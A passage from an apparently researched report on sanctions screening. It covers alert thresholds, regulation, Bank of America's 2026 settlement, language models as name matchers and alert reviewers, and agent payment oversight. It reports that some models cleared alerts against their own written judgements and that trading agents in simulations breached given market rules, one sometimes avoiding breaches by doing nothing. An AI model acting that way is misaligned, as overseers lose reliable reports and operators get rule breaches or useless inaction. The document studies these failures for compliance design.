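The $20 review cost is plausible. Analysts typically spend 5 to 20 minutes on an alert, according to the consultancy Davies in *Secondary Sanctions Screening*. At $60 an hour, that costs $5 to $20. The cost of a miss is much harder to estimate. OFSI fined Deutsche Bank's London branch £165,000 over two payments, but regulators never discover many misses and respond to others with a letter. If the average miss cost only $10,000, the cutoff would be one in 500, and the invented bank would then spend $100,000 on reviews to prevent $90,000 of losses.

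The following table extends the invented example to other thresholds, with reviews at $20 and misses at $100,000.

| Threshold | Alerts | True matches caught, of 10 | Precision | Cost of reviews | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 400 | 6 | 1.5% | $8,000 | $400,000 | $408,000 |
| 90 | 1,500 | 8 | 0.53% | $30,000 | $200,000 | $230,000 |
| 85 | 5,000 | 9 | 0.18% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
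| 80 | 25,000 | 10 | 0.04% | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 85 adds 3,500 alerts and catches one more sanctioned party. That is better than one catch per 5,000 alerts, so the change is worthwhile. Lowering it again to 80 also catches one more, but adds 20,000 alerts.

To apply the rule, a bank has to convert similarity scores into probabilities. In the table, fewer than one alert in 500 is a true match at a threshold of 85, so a score of 85 does not mean an 85 percent chance of a match. The bank can estimate the probability from the outcomes of past alerts, but it may have only a handful of true matches to learn from.

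The rule also counts only the costs entered into it. If every false positive also cost $30 in delays and complaints, the cutoff would rise to about one in 2,000. When a forbidden payment helps fund a weapons programme, most of the harm never appears in the bank's accounts. A bank that considers only its own losses will therefore set its threshold higher than the public would want.

A $20 review would make no sense for an agent that buys data files for ten cents each, but the agent can often buy from someone else. If declining costs it only ten cents, under the rule it should refuse even when the chance of a match is one in a million. That may be reasonable for one buyer, but if every agent did the same, an innocent seller who shared a name with a listed person could lose all their automated customers.

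### Why strict liability does not mean a threshold of zero

At a threshold of 85, the hypothetical bank should expect to make one forbidden payment a month, and it would be strictly liable for that payment. It could try to avoid this by reviewing every payment, but at ten minutes each, a million reviews would take about 167,000 hours, or a month's work for roughly 1,000 people.

Overworked reviewers also make mistakes. *Guidelines for establishing and maintaining effective sanctions screening system* (2024), from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, describes an institution that loosened its matching to catch more altered names without first checking how many alerts this would produce. Its staff could not keep up and closed alerts as false positives without investigating them properly.

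A lower threshold can therefore lead to more forbidden payments. Suppose that careful reviewers recognise 98 percent of the true matches they see. If a threshold of 85 catches 90 percent of true matches, the bank stops about 88 percent overall. If a threshold of 80 catches every true match but produces so many alerts that reviewers recognise only 80 percent of them, the bank stops 80 percent. The law treats a true match that a tired reviewer clears the same as one that the software never found.

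No US sanctions rule tells a bank what threshold to use, and Latvijas Banka notes that OFAC's regulations do not explicitly require any particular kind of screening. A bank is liable for the prohibited payment itself, so strict liability affects the cost rule through M, the cost of a miss. If the law punished only deliberate violations, an honest miss would carry no penalty and M would be small. Strict liability makes M much larger, but not infinite, because OFAC and OFSI consider a firm's controls when deciding how to respond to a violation.

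Still, a bank cannot treat fines as an ordinary business expense. The cost rule can help justify a general setting that will let through some unknown matches, but it is a poor defence for leaving a known fault unrepaired, which OFAC called reckless in the Bank of America case.

Regulators accept some deliberate gaps in screening. OFAC, like the Wolfsberg Group, does not generally expect firms to screen for weak aliases. Latvijas Banka approves of an institution that left them out after assessing the risk and recording its reasons, but criticises another that left them out with no record. The second institution also did not know that its data supplier had reclassified some strong aliases as weak, so it was failing to screen names it should have covered.

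### How banks tune the threshold

A real bank cannot fill in a table like the one above, because it doesn't see the true matches it misses. To look for them, staff can take a random sample of comparisons that scored just below the threshold and investigate them as if they had raised alerts. If the threshold is 85, they might examine scores from 80 to 84. A true match in this sample suggests that the threshold is too high or that the software handles some kind of name badly. Staff can also sample alerts just above the threshold. If these are almost never true matches, the bank may be able to raise the threshold. But a few hundred comparisons with no true match cannot show that the rate of true matches is below one in 5,000.

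Banks therefore also test with planted matches. Latvijas Banka recommends combining two kinds of test. In a production data test, the bank reruns its own customers or past payments at the proposed setting and counts the alerts. This shows how much work the change would create, but reveals little about missed matches. In a synthetic data test, the bank feeds the system listed names, altered versions of them and innocent names. The testers know the correct answer for every record, so they can count both missed matches and false positives.

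Testers alter names and birth dates to imitate typing mistakes and attempts at disguise. They delete or swap letters, join or reorder words, replace a first name with an initial, or switch the day and month of a birth date. An alert counts as a success only if at least one name it returns has a real link to the listed party. Otherwise a system could pass by raising alerts about the wrong people.

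In 2023 Latvijas Banka tested 45 screening systems at 22 institutions. It judged most of the institutions' automated systems effective overall but found deficiencies at every institution. Its guidance calls for a full test at least every 18 months and after any major change of settings, with at least 1,500 records. The common causes of poor performance it lists include software left on factory settings and test environments that differ from the live system. Even a thorough test measures recall only for the alterations the testers included.

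In New York, some of this is a legal duty under Part 504, a rule the state's Department of Financial Services adopted in June 2016. Under the text that Justia publishes, a regulated institution must have a filtering programme "reasonably designed" to stop transactions that OFAC prohibits. The rule sets no threshold, but the institution must base its matching on an assessment of its own risks and test the system end to end before and after putting it into use. It must also keep checking whether the threshold still suits those risks, document how the system is meant to work, and control and audit any changes. If it finds something that needs material improvement, it must record the problem and its plan for fixing it, and the regulator can inspect those records.

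Each year the institution's board or senior officers must also certify that they have taken the steps needed to confirm compliance, according to Standard Chartered's *Deep dive New York State DFS Rule 504* (2017). The proposed rule had appeared to impose strict liability for the programme itself. After the industry objected, the department replaced this with a reasonableness standard, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML* (2016).

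A New York bank is therefore strictly liable for forbidden payments under federal law, while Part 504 holds its software to a reasonableness standard. If the bank pays a listed person, it violates federal law even if it 
followed Part 504 carefully. It can also violate Part 504 without making a forbidden payment, for example by never testing its threshold.

The Wolfsberg Group's screening guidance also recommends adapting screening to risk, despite strict liability, because no system can detect every altered name. It advises banks to record their reasons for each threshold and to have independent testers check that the settings produce the expected alerts. A bank may require exact matches for some lists and use fuzzy matching for others. When it discovers a missed match, it should look for the cause and consider searching past payments for similar misses. The group's member banks pay for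 reviewing false positives, so they have a financial reason to support a flexible approach, but the guidance largely agrees with Part 504 on testing and documentation.

Federal guidance on banks' statistical models has become less demanding. In April 2026 the main US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance and withdrew a 2021 statement about models used against money laundering (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. But Part 504 covers any technology that a regulated institution uses to match names, so it would still apply to a language model.

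### Language models as matchers

Before researchers tried large language models, they tested simpler language processing. Kim and Yang built a prototype that combined the edit distance between names with details such as the date and place of birth. In one version people set the weight of each detail, and in the other the software learned the weights from the data. Their pilot used 350 records, 35 of them for sanctioned parties.

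At a threshold of 85, the version with fixed weights missed five sanctioned parties and flagged 149 innocent ones. The version with learned weights missed none but flagged 212 innocent parties. When Kim and Yang raised the threshold to 90, the learned version flagged 149 innocent parties but missed one sanctioned party, Roshan Shirkat, which had scored 89.79. At $20 a review, the higher threshold would have saved $1,260. However, the pilot was small, and one in ten of its records belonged to a sanctioned party, a far higher share than a bank would see.

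Allen and Hatfield, who devised the Mellat look-alike, found in 2025 that language models could reduce both kinds of error at once. They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of four families: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Mistral's models and Amazon's Nova. Each model compared 689 names and addresses with themselves, a plausible variant, a look-alike and an unrelated string, for a total of 2,756 comparisons. The researchers gave the model an explanation of the task and examples of matches and non-matches, then had it rate its confidence that the two strings matched as a whole number from 0 to 100.

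The best of the older methods was the weighted ratio, which chooses among several string comparisons depending on how much the two strings differ in length. Allen and Hatfield normalised the text before applying it. On average across thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger language models produced 92 percent fewer false positives than the weighted ratio and found about 11 percent more true matches. The smaller models produced 80 percent fewer false positives, with the same gain in true matches. The 11 percent is a relative increase, so if the weighted ratio found 80 true matches, the language models would find about 89.

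The threshold also affected the language models much less than the string methods. Raising it made the string methods miss many more true matches, because their scores were spread widely. The language models mostly scored look-alikes below 10 and true variants above 90, so changing the threshold from 80 to 95 made little difference. Allen and Hatfield suggest that a bank could therefore choose a very high threshold without losing many matches.

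This stability has a drawback under strict liability. If a model scores a true match 0, the bank cannot catch it by lowering the threshold a little. The scale is also too coarse for the cost rule. The lowest score above 0 is 1, and if that meant a 1 percent probability, it would be fifty times the one-in-5,000 cutoff. Many comparisons that deserve a review could therefore score 0.

### Making the models fast enough

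The string methods completed 400 comparisons in about 7 milliseconds. The larger language models took an average of 180 seconds, more than 10,000 times as long. At 0.45 seconds per comparison, checking one payee against 10,000 listed names one at a time would take 75 minutes.

Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade, which uses a language model only when simpler methods leave the answer uncertain. It first returns a score of 100 if the two strings are identical. Otherwise, it calculates their weighted ratio. A ratio below 45 gets a final score of 0, and a ratio above 98 gets 100. The language model scores the remaining comparisons.

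The cascade cut the larger models' average time for 400 comparisons from 180 seconds to 99, with almost no change in accuracy. With the fastest large model, Mistral Large, it took 49 seconds. The savings could be greater in a bank, because almost all the listed names a bank compares with a payee's name are unrelated to it, whereas half of the test comparisons were between identical or unrelated strings.

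Allen and Hatfield chose the bounds of 45 and 98 by looking at the errors in their own test data, so the bounds may suit other data less well. The lower bound is more dangerous because it can dismiss a true match before it reaches the language model. The Russian name Алексей and its English spelling "Alexey" have no characters in common, so a string method scores them 0 unless the software transliterates one of them first. At that score, the cascade would dismiss the pair without passing it to the language model, which might have recognised the name.

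### How far the results apply

Half of Allen and Hatfield's comparisons were true matches, so their precision figures would not hold at a real bank. If the invented bank, with its threshold of 85, achieved the same relative improvements, it would catch all ten sanctioned parties and its false positives would fall from 4,991 to about 400. That would save over 4,500 reviews a month. Its precision would rise from 0.18 percent to about 2.4 percent, so more than 97 percent of its alerts would still be false.

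Even this assumes that the improvements carry over to ordinary payments. OpenAI's GPT-4o helped to write the test variants, and Allen and Hatfield checked them in small batches. They excluded GPT-4o from the matchers they tested to keep the test independent. But language models learn from much of the same text, so variants written by one model may be easier for another to recognise than a clerk's spelling of an unfamiliar foreign name.

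Nobody in the experiment was trying to fool the models either, whereas a sanctioned company can choose the trading name on its invoices and try another if a payment fails. The results also provide little evidence about personal names, which are among the hardest to match. Allen and Hatfield left them out because many of those on OFAC's lists are phonetic transliterations.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) provides a test built from real records in 293 datasets from 45 jurisdictions. Human analysts decided whether pairs of records referred to the same person or organisation. Huyut (2026) reports in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* that language models did better on this test than a rule-based matcher. Most of their errors came from names written in different scripts and from treating small discrepancies, such as dates one day apart, as evidence that the records belonged to different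 people.

The benchmark describes the gap between matchers with F1 scores of 91 and 99 percent as a large practical difference. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score gives missed matches and false alerts equal weight, which makes it a poor guide for sanctions screening. A matcher that raises no false alerts but misses one true match in six has an F1 of 91 percent. So does one that finds every true match but is wrong in one alert out of six. The first matcher would cause violations, while the second would only create extra work.

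### Testing personal names

Huyut, who works at the Turkish bank Kuveyt Türk, tested language models on the personal names that Allen and Hatfield left out. He created 12,200 fictional customers, 1,200 of them based on people on the UK and EU sanctions lists. Some of these names were spelled as listed, while others contained typing errors or used Turkish spellings, such as "Abdurrahman" for the Arabic name Abd al-Rahman. The other 11,000 customers were innocent, including namesakes with different birth dates and people with similar surnames.

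In the first stage, ordinary fuzzy matching with a threshold of 85 found every listed person whose name was unchanged, but only 69 percent of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. Huyut then added embeddings, which represent each name as a list of numbers so that a computer can find similar names without counting letters. This raised the figure to 74 percent for Arabic names, and from 90.5 to 96 percent for Russian and other Cyrillic names in Turkish spelling.

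In the second stage, three language models that a bank could run on its own computers reviewed the alerts. Each model received a written policy, the customer's details and the full list entry, and could clear an alert only if the birth dates clearly conflicted or the names were plainly different. Huyut compared the models with a simple rule that cleared an alert only when the birth dates conflicted.

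The three models were much better than the date rule at clearing innocent customers. Fuzzy matching had flagged 1,653 of them. The date rule left 298 for further investigation, while the best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, left seven. But the models wrongly cleared between 1.5 and 2.2 percent of the listed people who had been flagged. In Huyut's preregistered analysis, this was about as good as the date rule's 1.8 percent.

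He then found a mistake in his own data. The program that made small changes to birth dates had made larger ones for 21 listed people, so their dates really did conflict with the list. The date rule had missed only these people. With them excluded, the models missed between 1.6 and 2.2 percent and failed Huyut's test of whether they were as safe as the rule.

The correction makes the date rule look somewhat better than it is. Once Huyut had removed the 21 people, no listed person in the data had a seriously wrong birth date, so the rule could not fail. Real records contain such errors, and the 21 cases show that the rule will clear a listed person whenever the recorded date is wrong enough.

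One model often treated small date differences as conflicts, despite a policy against doing so. Another treated names as different because of a typo or a change in word order. The third sometimes wrote an explanation that called for escalation, then cleared the alert. Huyut concludes that a bank should use such models only after a fixed rule has checked the dates, and should escalate every alert in which the name is in doubt.

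Under the cost rule, the date rule and Gemma are closer than these error rates suggest. Suppose a bank has 5,000 alerts about customers, nine of them true, and that Huyut's rates apply. The date rule would leave about 900 false positives and Gemma about 20, so Gemma would save roughly $17,600 in reviews. It would also miss an extra 1.6 percent of the nine true matches, or 0.14 on average, which would cost $14,400 at $100,000 per miss. At $125,000 per miss, the extra misses would cost slightly more than Gemma saves. The difference is small because the date rule already removes most of the false positives, leaving fewer for the language model to remove.

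### Cheap reviews and lower thresholds

OpenSanctions uses two language models to decide whether entries on different lists describe the same person. According to *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), one model acts as an analyst and proposes an answer. The second is told to act as a senior reviewer and look for reasons to distrust that answer. If the models disagree, a person decides. The models also receive written advice for each type of list, such as a warning not to merge the Real IRA with the Provisional IRA.

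In one case, two records described deputy members of Austrian municipal councils, one in Schlins and the other in Schruns. The conventional software gave them a similarity of 0.97, but the language model kept them separate because Schlins and Schruns are different villages. OpenSanctions has also seen models treat it as unlikely that a defence minister could later become prime minister. OpenSanctions gives no error rates, and comparing the models' answers cannot reveal a mistake that both make. It also uses the models to organise a database, and a bank would need stronger evidence before letting them release payments.

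OpenSanctions points out that false positives become cheap if no human has to read them. Under the cost rule, a bank should then lower its first threshold. If a language model could review an alert for two cents instead of $20, the cutoff would fall from one in 5,000 to one in five million. The bank could send the model far more weak matches and ask people to review only those the model could not clear.

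Lowering the threshold and having a language model review the alerts could help with the largest source of misses in Huyut's test, the 31 percent of listed people with Turkish spellings of Arabic names who never raised an alert. If a much lower threshold caught all of them and the model then wrongly cleared 2 percent of true matches, the bank would find 98 of every 100 such people, compared with 69 under the original threshold with perfect reviewers.

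## Reviewing, escalating and releasing alerts

When the score for "Mellat Ins. Co." reaches the match threshold, the bank's software holds the wholesaler's payment and adds an alert to a queue. The bank can still make a forbidden payment if a reviewer misreads the alert or if other software releases the money before a reviewer decides.

### From hold to decision

A level-1 analyst, the first reviewer, compares the payee or customer with the list entry. The analyst follows a written policy like the one Huyut gave to language models. Under that policy, a reviewer can clear an alert only if the birth dates conflict or the names are plainly different. A different nationality is not enough by itself. The analyst sends every other alert to a level-2 investigator, which is called escalation.

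The investigator has more authority and can look for missing information. For the Mellat payment, the investigator might ask the wholesaler for its contract or the payee's bank for a company registration number. Many banks also require a second person to approve the decision. This adds little if the second person only reads the first one's conclusion, so OpenSanctions instructs its second model to look for reasons to distrust the first.

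The bank then releases, rejects or blocks the payment, and reports a rejection or a block to OFAC. A late report can itself be a violation. In its 2014 settlement with Bank of America, OFAC cited the bank for failing to file timely reports on five accounts that belonged to four listed drug traffickers.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes bank analysts who review money-laundering alerts and can close an alert, escalate it or keep monitoring the customer. Continued monitoring doesn't work for a sanctions match, because the next payment would already be a violation.

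The bank holds a payment while an alert about it awaits review, so a slow review delays the payment but breaks no rule. A customer, however, can usually keep using their account while an alert about them is waiting. At Halifax, the sanctioned customer's account stayed open for the 13 days between the alert and the start of the review.

Clear instructions don't guarantee correct reviews. Orrick (2022), a law firm, describes a bank whose procedures required analysts to escalate an alert whenever the first name, the last name and any one other field matched. Its analysts cleared such alerts anyway, and the bank settled 145 apparent violations of narcotics sanctions for $9,766. A few lines of code could have enforced the rule by disabling the "clear" button for those alerts.

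Banks also check a selection of finished reviews. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, wants this quality control to cover how accurate and detailed each review is. A checker cannot tell from a one-word note such as "cleared" whether the review was accurate.

### Shortcuts through the queue

Since nearly all alerts are false, banks use several shortcuts to save reviewers' time. Each can repeat or prolong a particular kind of mistake.

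Prioritisation puts the most worrying alerts at the front of the queue. If a strong match and 200 weak ones arrive on the same morning, it makes sense to review the strong one first. But a wrongly ranked alert may wait for months, and if the queue never empties, reviewers may never reach the low-priority alerts.

A suppression rule automatically releases a new alert that is identical to one an analyst has already cleared. Suppose the wholesaler makes a monthly payment to a translator who happens to share a listed person's name. Without the rule, an analyst would have to clear the same translator twelve times a year.

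The suppression rule also repeats any mistake in the original review. Suppose a listed person is due to receive twelve monthly payments, and each review has a 2 percent chance of wrongly clearing them. If an analyst reviews every payment from scratch, the bank makes about 0.02 forbidden payments on average before an analyst catches one and stops the rest. With the rule, a mistake in the first review releases all twelve, so the average is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24, about twelve times as many. The real difference is probably smaller, because an analyst who sees that a colleague cleared the last alert will often do the same.

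A list of cleared customers goes further, because it exempts a person from certain alerts, not just one exact combination of details. It spares a customer with a common name from repeated questions. But a clearance that was justified when it was given can go out of date if a sanctions authority adds the customer to its list, or adds an alias or birth date showing that the customer was the listed person all along. A bank can limit this risk by cancelling a clearance whenever the customer's record or the list entry changes, and by giving every clearance an expiry date.

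### Bank of America's 2026 settlement

In October 2026, Bank of America agreed to pay OFAC $11,662,930 to settle 475 apparent violations. Between September 2021 and April 2025, it had handled transactions worth about $14.8 million that it should have stopped, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), a specialist's summary of the case. TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration’s Anti-Corruption Priorities* puts the whole action, including this settlement, at more than $1.21 billion, nearly all of it a money-laundering penalty from another part of the Treasury.

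| What went wrong | Transactions | Value | Where the process failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to or through 35 blocked banks | 403 | $14,340,100 | Late filter updates, wrong clearances, automatic suppression |
| Exact matches ranked low or medium | 31 | $56,258 | Prioritisation |
| Supplier's list file out of date | 6 | $100,828 | List data |
| List update failed to load | 26 | $146,543 | List data |
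| Alert about a business owner dismissed, then left in a backlog | 6 | $340 | Review and staffing |
| Money moved out of restricted accounts | 3 | $189,869 | Handling after the restriction |

The last count is what remains of the 475 after subtracting the others.

The 403 payments trace back to May 2021, when Bank of America automated its choice of intermediary banks, using a routing directory bought from a supplier. Cross-border payments often pass through intermediaries because the payer's and payee's banks may not hold accounts with each other. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, OFAC blocked a number of Russian banks, but they remained in the directory. Bank of America's own software could therefore route a customer's otherwise lawful payment through a blocked bank.

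The bank screened each payment after generating its details, but some still got through. Some went out just after OFAC blocked an intermediary, before the bank updated its filter. Others triggered alerts that analysts mistook for false positives, so the analysts approved the payments. A suppression rule automatically released others because they matched alerts that analysts had already cleared. Mr. Sanctions gives no separate counts for these three causes, so we can't tell how many payments the suppression rule released.

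Bank of America discovered in March 2022 that its directory contained blocked banks. It tried several fixes, and in January 2023 it introduced an automated process that removed them. Yet the 403 payments continued until March 2025. Staff could still enter a route by hand and customers could name their own intermediaries, which may explain the later payments. The bank did only one narrow search of its past payments, and it found the full extent of the problem only after OFAC sent a subpoena in January 2025.

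The bank's customer screening system gave alerts a low or medium priority even when a customer's name and birth date both matched a blocked person's exactly. Three blocked people made 31 transactions through their accounts while the alerts were awaiting review. The bank corrected the ranking fault in February 2024, six months after identifying it.

Outdated lists caused 32 more violations. In May and June 2023, a supplier's mistake left changes to the SDN List out of Bank of America's screening file for about five weeks. Another American bank later in the payment chain blocked one of the resulting payments, but Bank of America took about another month to find the error. In February 2025, a fault in Bank of America's own systems kept the previous day's additions out of the file, and the bank processed 26 transactions that day for a newly blocked ship management company.

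The $340 case shows how a wrong clearance can go uncorrected even after a second alert. In May 2023, an analyst dismissed an alert about a newly sanctioned person who owned a business, so the business's account stayed open. In September, the bank moved to a new screening platform and rescreened all its customers, which raised the alert again. But rescreening produced more alerts than the bank was prepared to handle, and nobody recognised the problem until about July 2024.

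Such backlogs last so long because review teams have little spare capacity. Suppose a team can review 500 alerts a day and normally receives 450. If rescreening adds 15,000 alerts at once, the team can review only 50 of them a day, so the last one waits 300 working days. A bank that plans to rescreen all its customers can estimate the number of alerts in advance and hire reviewers, or rescreen in batches.

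In the last case, the bank correctly restricted two business accounts in April 2025 because OFAC had sanctioned someone authorised to sign for them. About a week later, the owner, the signer's adult child, asked to close the accounts and move the money to an unrestricted one. Anti-money-laundering staff misunderstood the rule and approved the request, and branch staff moved $189,869. Sanctions staff blocked the new accounts before the owner could use the money.

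None of the causes Mr. Sanctions lists is a failure to recognise a similar name. The list files lacked the newly sanctioned parties, so even a perfect algorithm could not have matched them. In the ranking case, the software had already found an exact match. Analysts and the suppression rule released payments that the software had stopped. In the case behind Bank of America's 2014 settlement, however, the software did fail to match people with multi-part surnames.

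Better matching might still have helped indirectly, because fewer false positives would have given analysts more time for each alert and reduced the rescreening backlog. The case probably understates how often matching fails, because an investigator can find the record of a wrongly cleared alert years later, while a name that never raised an alert leaves almost no record.

### Ten seconds to decide

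Holding a payment for review works only if the payment can wait. The European Union's Instant Payments Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), requires the payee to have the money within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order. If the payer's bank gets no confirmation in that time, it must immediately restore the payer's account. Even a five-minute human review would take thirty times as long as the regulation allows.

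The regulation resolves this by relying on banks' daily screening of their own customers. Banks must not check the payer and payee against the EU's asset-freeze lists again during the transfer. An analyst can then review an alert about a customer without delaying a payment, although the customer may be able to send money until the bank acts.

The ban on checking again covers only EU asset freezes and EU bans on making funds available to someone. Banks may still act during a transfer to comply with other kinds of EU restrictions, with sanctions from outside the EU such as OFAC's, or with money-laundering law. A European bank exposed to US sanctions may therefore still have to resolve alerts within ten seconds.

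Relying on each bank to screen its own customers also removes a second check. Suppose each bank has a one-in-ten chance of missing a particular listed person. If both banks check the name and their errors are independent, both will miss the person only once in a hundred cases. In practice the gain is smaller, because two banks may buy the same faulty data. Still, during the supplier's error in 2023, another bank stopped a payment that Bank of America had let through.

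To deter lax screening, EU member states must set maximum fines of at least 10 percent of a bank's annual turnover. Banks must report what share of payments they reject because of sanctions, and the European Commission has until October 2028 to assess how well the new approach works.

US guidance leaves more of the choice to banks. In *Sanctions Compliance Guidance for Instant Payment Systems* (2022), OFAC advises each bank to decide whether and how to screen instant payments based on its own risks. Like the Wolfsberg Group, OFAC considers purely domestic payments less risky. It also considers a payment less risky if it fits customer behaviour the bank has already vetted than if it is unusually large or goes to a new foreign payee.

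OFAC notes that a payment of any size can be a violation. Past behaviour is also an imperfect guide. Bank of America's suppression rule released payments because they matched earlier ones that analysts had cleared.

OFAC also encourages the designers of instant payment systems to build in exception processing, where a suspicious payment is taken out of the instant system so that staff have time to investigate. It suggests giving the banks involved a way to send each other questions, too. Without that, a bank may have to choose between paying with too little information and refusing many innocent people. An automated payer needs both features, because an agent that can only pay or refuse can't hold a payment while it waits for an answer.

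### Language models as reviewers

A language model is the only reviewer that could read an alert's full details within ten seconds. The models in Huyut's test typically took 1.4 to 9.4 seconds per alert, depending on the model. The slowest would leave almost no time for the rest of the payment, and none would leave enough time for a customer to send a passport. Allen and Hatfield expect banks to keep language models for the difficult cases in fast payments, and to use them more widely in slower work such as opening accounts.

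In its guidance, OFAC mentions artificial intelligence as a way to reduce false positives and encourages banks to use it where their own risk assessments support it. But there is still little evidence on letting models clear alerts, and the most useful public test is Huyut's.

Huyut's models each had to record a judgement about the name, a judgement about the birth date and a final decision, so it is possible to trace why each model wrongly cleared listed people. The table covers the 1,097 listed people who had raised an alert, leaving out those whose birth dates Huyut's program had altered too much.

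| Model | Wrongly cleared | Said the dates conflicted | Said the names differed | Cleared against its own judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

Simple code could catch most of these mistakes. In Qwen's 17 contradictory cases, a human who read only the explanation would have found nothing wrong. Huyut points out that a program could easily compare the judgements with the decision. He also recommends a fixed date rule, which would deal with the date errors.

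If both checks worked as intended, DeepSeek would be left with three wrong clearances (an error rate of about 0.3 percent), Qwen with one (about 0.1 percent) and Gemma with 11 (about 1 percent). Huyut did not test this combination, and the estimate is optimistic because it assumes that a model would judge the names correctly once it could no longer use the dates as a reason for clearing an alert. The estimate also relies on the same errors that suggested the checks.

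How the system handles a model's failure to answer is just as important. In the pilot, a fourth model, GLM-5.3, gave a usable decision for only 59 percent of 150 alerts, because its hidden reasoning used up the space for its reply. Huyut's system escalated every alert with an unreadable reply, so the failures created extra work but released no alerts. If it had treated those replies as clearances, it would have released about two in five alerts without any review.

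Huyut recommends that people check a sample of the alerts that a model clears, since wrongly clearing an alert can miss a listed person. An investigator will see the escalated alerts anyway. But a random sample finds rare errors slowly. At the invented bank with 5,000 alerts a month, nine of them true, a model that wrongly clears 2 percent of true matches would make such a mistake about once every five or six months. If staff rechecked a tenth of its clearances, they would find one roughly every four and a half years. Planted alerts with known answers would reveal the problem much sooner.

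From July 2027, EU money-laundering law will also require "meaningful human intervention" in certain automated decisions, such as whether to keep a customer. Huyut warns that clearing an alert may count as one of these decisions. If so, a bank could not save work by clearing every alert without human involvement.

Reports from companies that already use such systems are less informative. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that looks for money mules, people who move criminal money through their accounts. Three analysts who used it for one month said its written explanations made alerts easier to assess. They liked being able to watch a suspicious account for a few weeks, but sanctions law doesn't allow this for a true match. Three favourable opinions also can't show whether the explanations led to correct decisions.

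*Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIA, an agent that screens the names of new customers for the payment service TikTok Pay. When ARIA is unsure, it asks a human expert and uses the answer in later cases. This could save experts from answering the same question repeatedly, but, as with a suppression rule, one mistake may affect many later customers. Huyut notes that the test used private data and no fixed written policy, so outsiders cannot easily check how well ARIA would work elsewhere.

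### What an agent needs from the people it asks

Suppose the wholesaler's agent notices that "Mellat Ins. Co." resembles a listed name and asks a person before sending the payment. Whether this prevents a violation depends largely on how that person and their company handle the question.

The payment has to stay on hold until an answer arrives. If the harness lets the agent continue after an hour without one, the money will be released whenever reviewers are too busy to reply in time. The hold must also cover other payments to the same payee, or the agent could pay the next invoice while the question about the first is still open.

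The question should go to someone who knows the rule. The Bank of America staff who approved moving $189,869 had the authority to do so but misunderstood how the restriction worked. At the wholesaler, an accounts clerk can confirm that an invoice is genuine, but may not know that a company half-owned by a blocked person is itself blocked. The harness can send questions about invoices to accounts and questions about sanctions to a compliance officer or outside lawyer.

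That person needs the original evidence as well as the agent's summary. For the Mellat payment, the evidence is the invoice, the payee's address and account details, and the list entry that caused the concern. A hurried reviewer could simply agree with a summary that ends "probably a different company", and Qwen's errors show that a wrong decision can come with a sensible explanation.

The reviewer's reply also has to be more precise than yes or no. A reviewer who refuses a payment must specify whether the agent should cancel it or leave the money frozen, because returning blocked property can itself be a violation. A reviewer who approves a payment must specify what the approval covers. Approval to pay one invoice should not become permission to pay the same company for years, after its owners or the sanctions lists have changed.

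Banks' own warnings raise a similar problem. In the euro area, the payer's bank must check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it does not, but the payer can still authorise the transfer. The wholesaler must therefore decide in advance which of these warnings its agent may resolve and which must go to a person.

Finally, a company needs enough reviewers to answer the agent's questions. An agent that makes 10,000 payments a day and asks about one in 200 produces 50 questions. At ten minutes each, these take one person more than eight hours. If a new model or a change in its instructions makes the agent ask about one payment in 50, answering will take four people. A company with only one reviewer will then have to choose, like an overloaded bank, between leaving payments waiting and letting the reviewer hurry and approve some that should have been stopped.

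## How often agents break rules they have been given

The easiest way to stop the wholesaler's agent from paying blocked people is to write the prohibition into its instructions. Whether a payment is lawful then depends on the model having the rule in its context, applying it correctly and prioritizing it over paying invoices. In 2026, several research groups tested whether agents do this by giving them rules in simulated businesses and counting the breaches, with no outsider trying to trick the agents.

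### Forbidden orders in a simulated market

The strongest models in these tests traded shares in *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which gave each agent $100,000 in imaginary money and three decisions a day for ten trading days. Before each decision, the agent saw the market's rules, its goal, its holdings and the current price. It could buy, sell, sell short, buy back shares it had sold short, or do nothing. Ordinary code then checked the order and carried it out or rejected it.

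The experiment used five sets of rules. The set modelled on mainland China banned short selling, banned selling shares on the day of purchase, and blocked any order once the price had moved more than 10 percent from the previous day's close. The US set had no daily price limit and allowed short selling up to a cap. The simulated price rose by about 15 percent on the fourth day and fell by about 15 percent on the seventh, so that agents would run into the price limits.

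| Model | Orders rejected | Orders that broke a market rule | Decisions that led to a trade | Sessions with no orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 8.0% | 15.6% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.5% | 11.5% | 38.0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 11.8% | 26.2% | 17.2% |

Some of the rejected orders failed for practical reasons, such as a lack of cash. The second column counts only breaches of the market's own rules, where Claude Fable and Kimi are almost level. Kimi's figures are the least certain, because it finished only 77 percent of its sessions.

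Astra's rejection rate is low in large part because it often placed no orders. This happened in 42.5 percent of its sessions, and Luo and colleagues count such a session as having a rejection rate of zero. Excluding sessions without orders raises Astra's rate to about 15.5 percent and Claude Fable's to about 12.9 percent, which reverses their order. An agent can avoid paying blocked people by making no payments, but then it is no use to the wholesaler.

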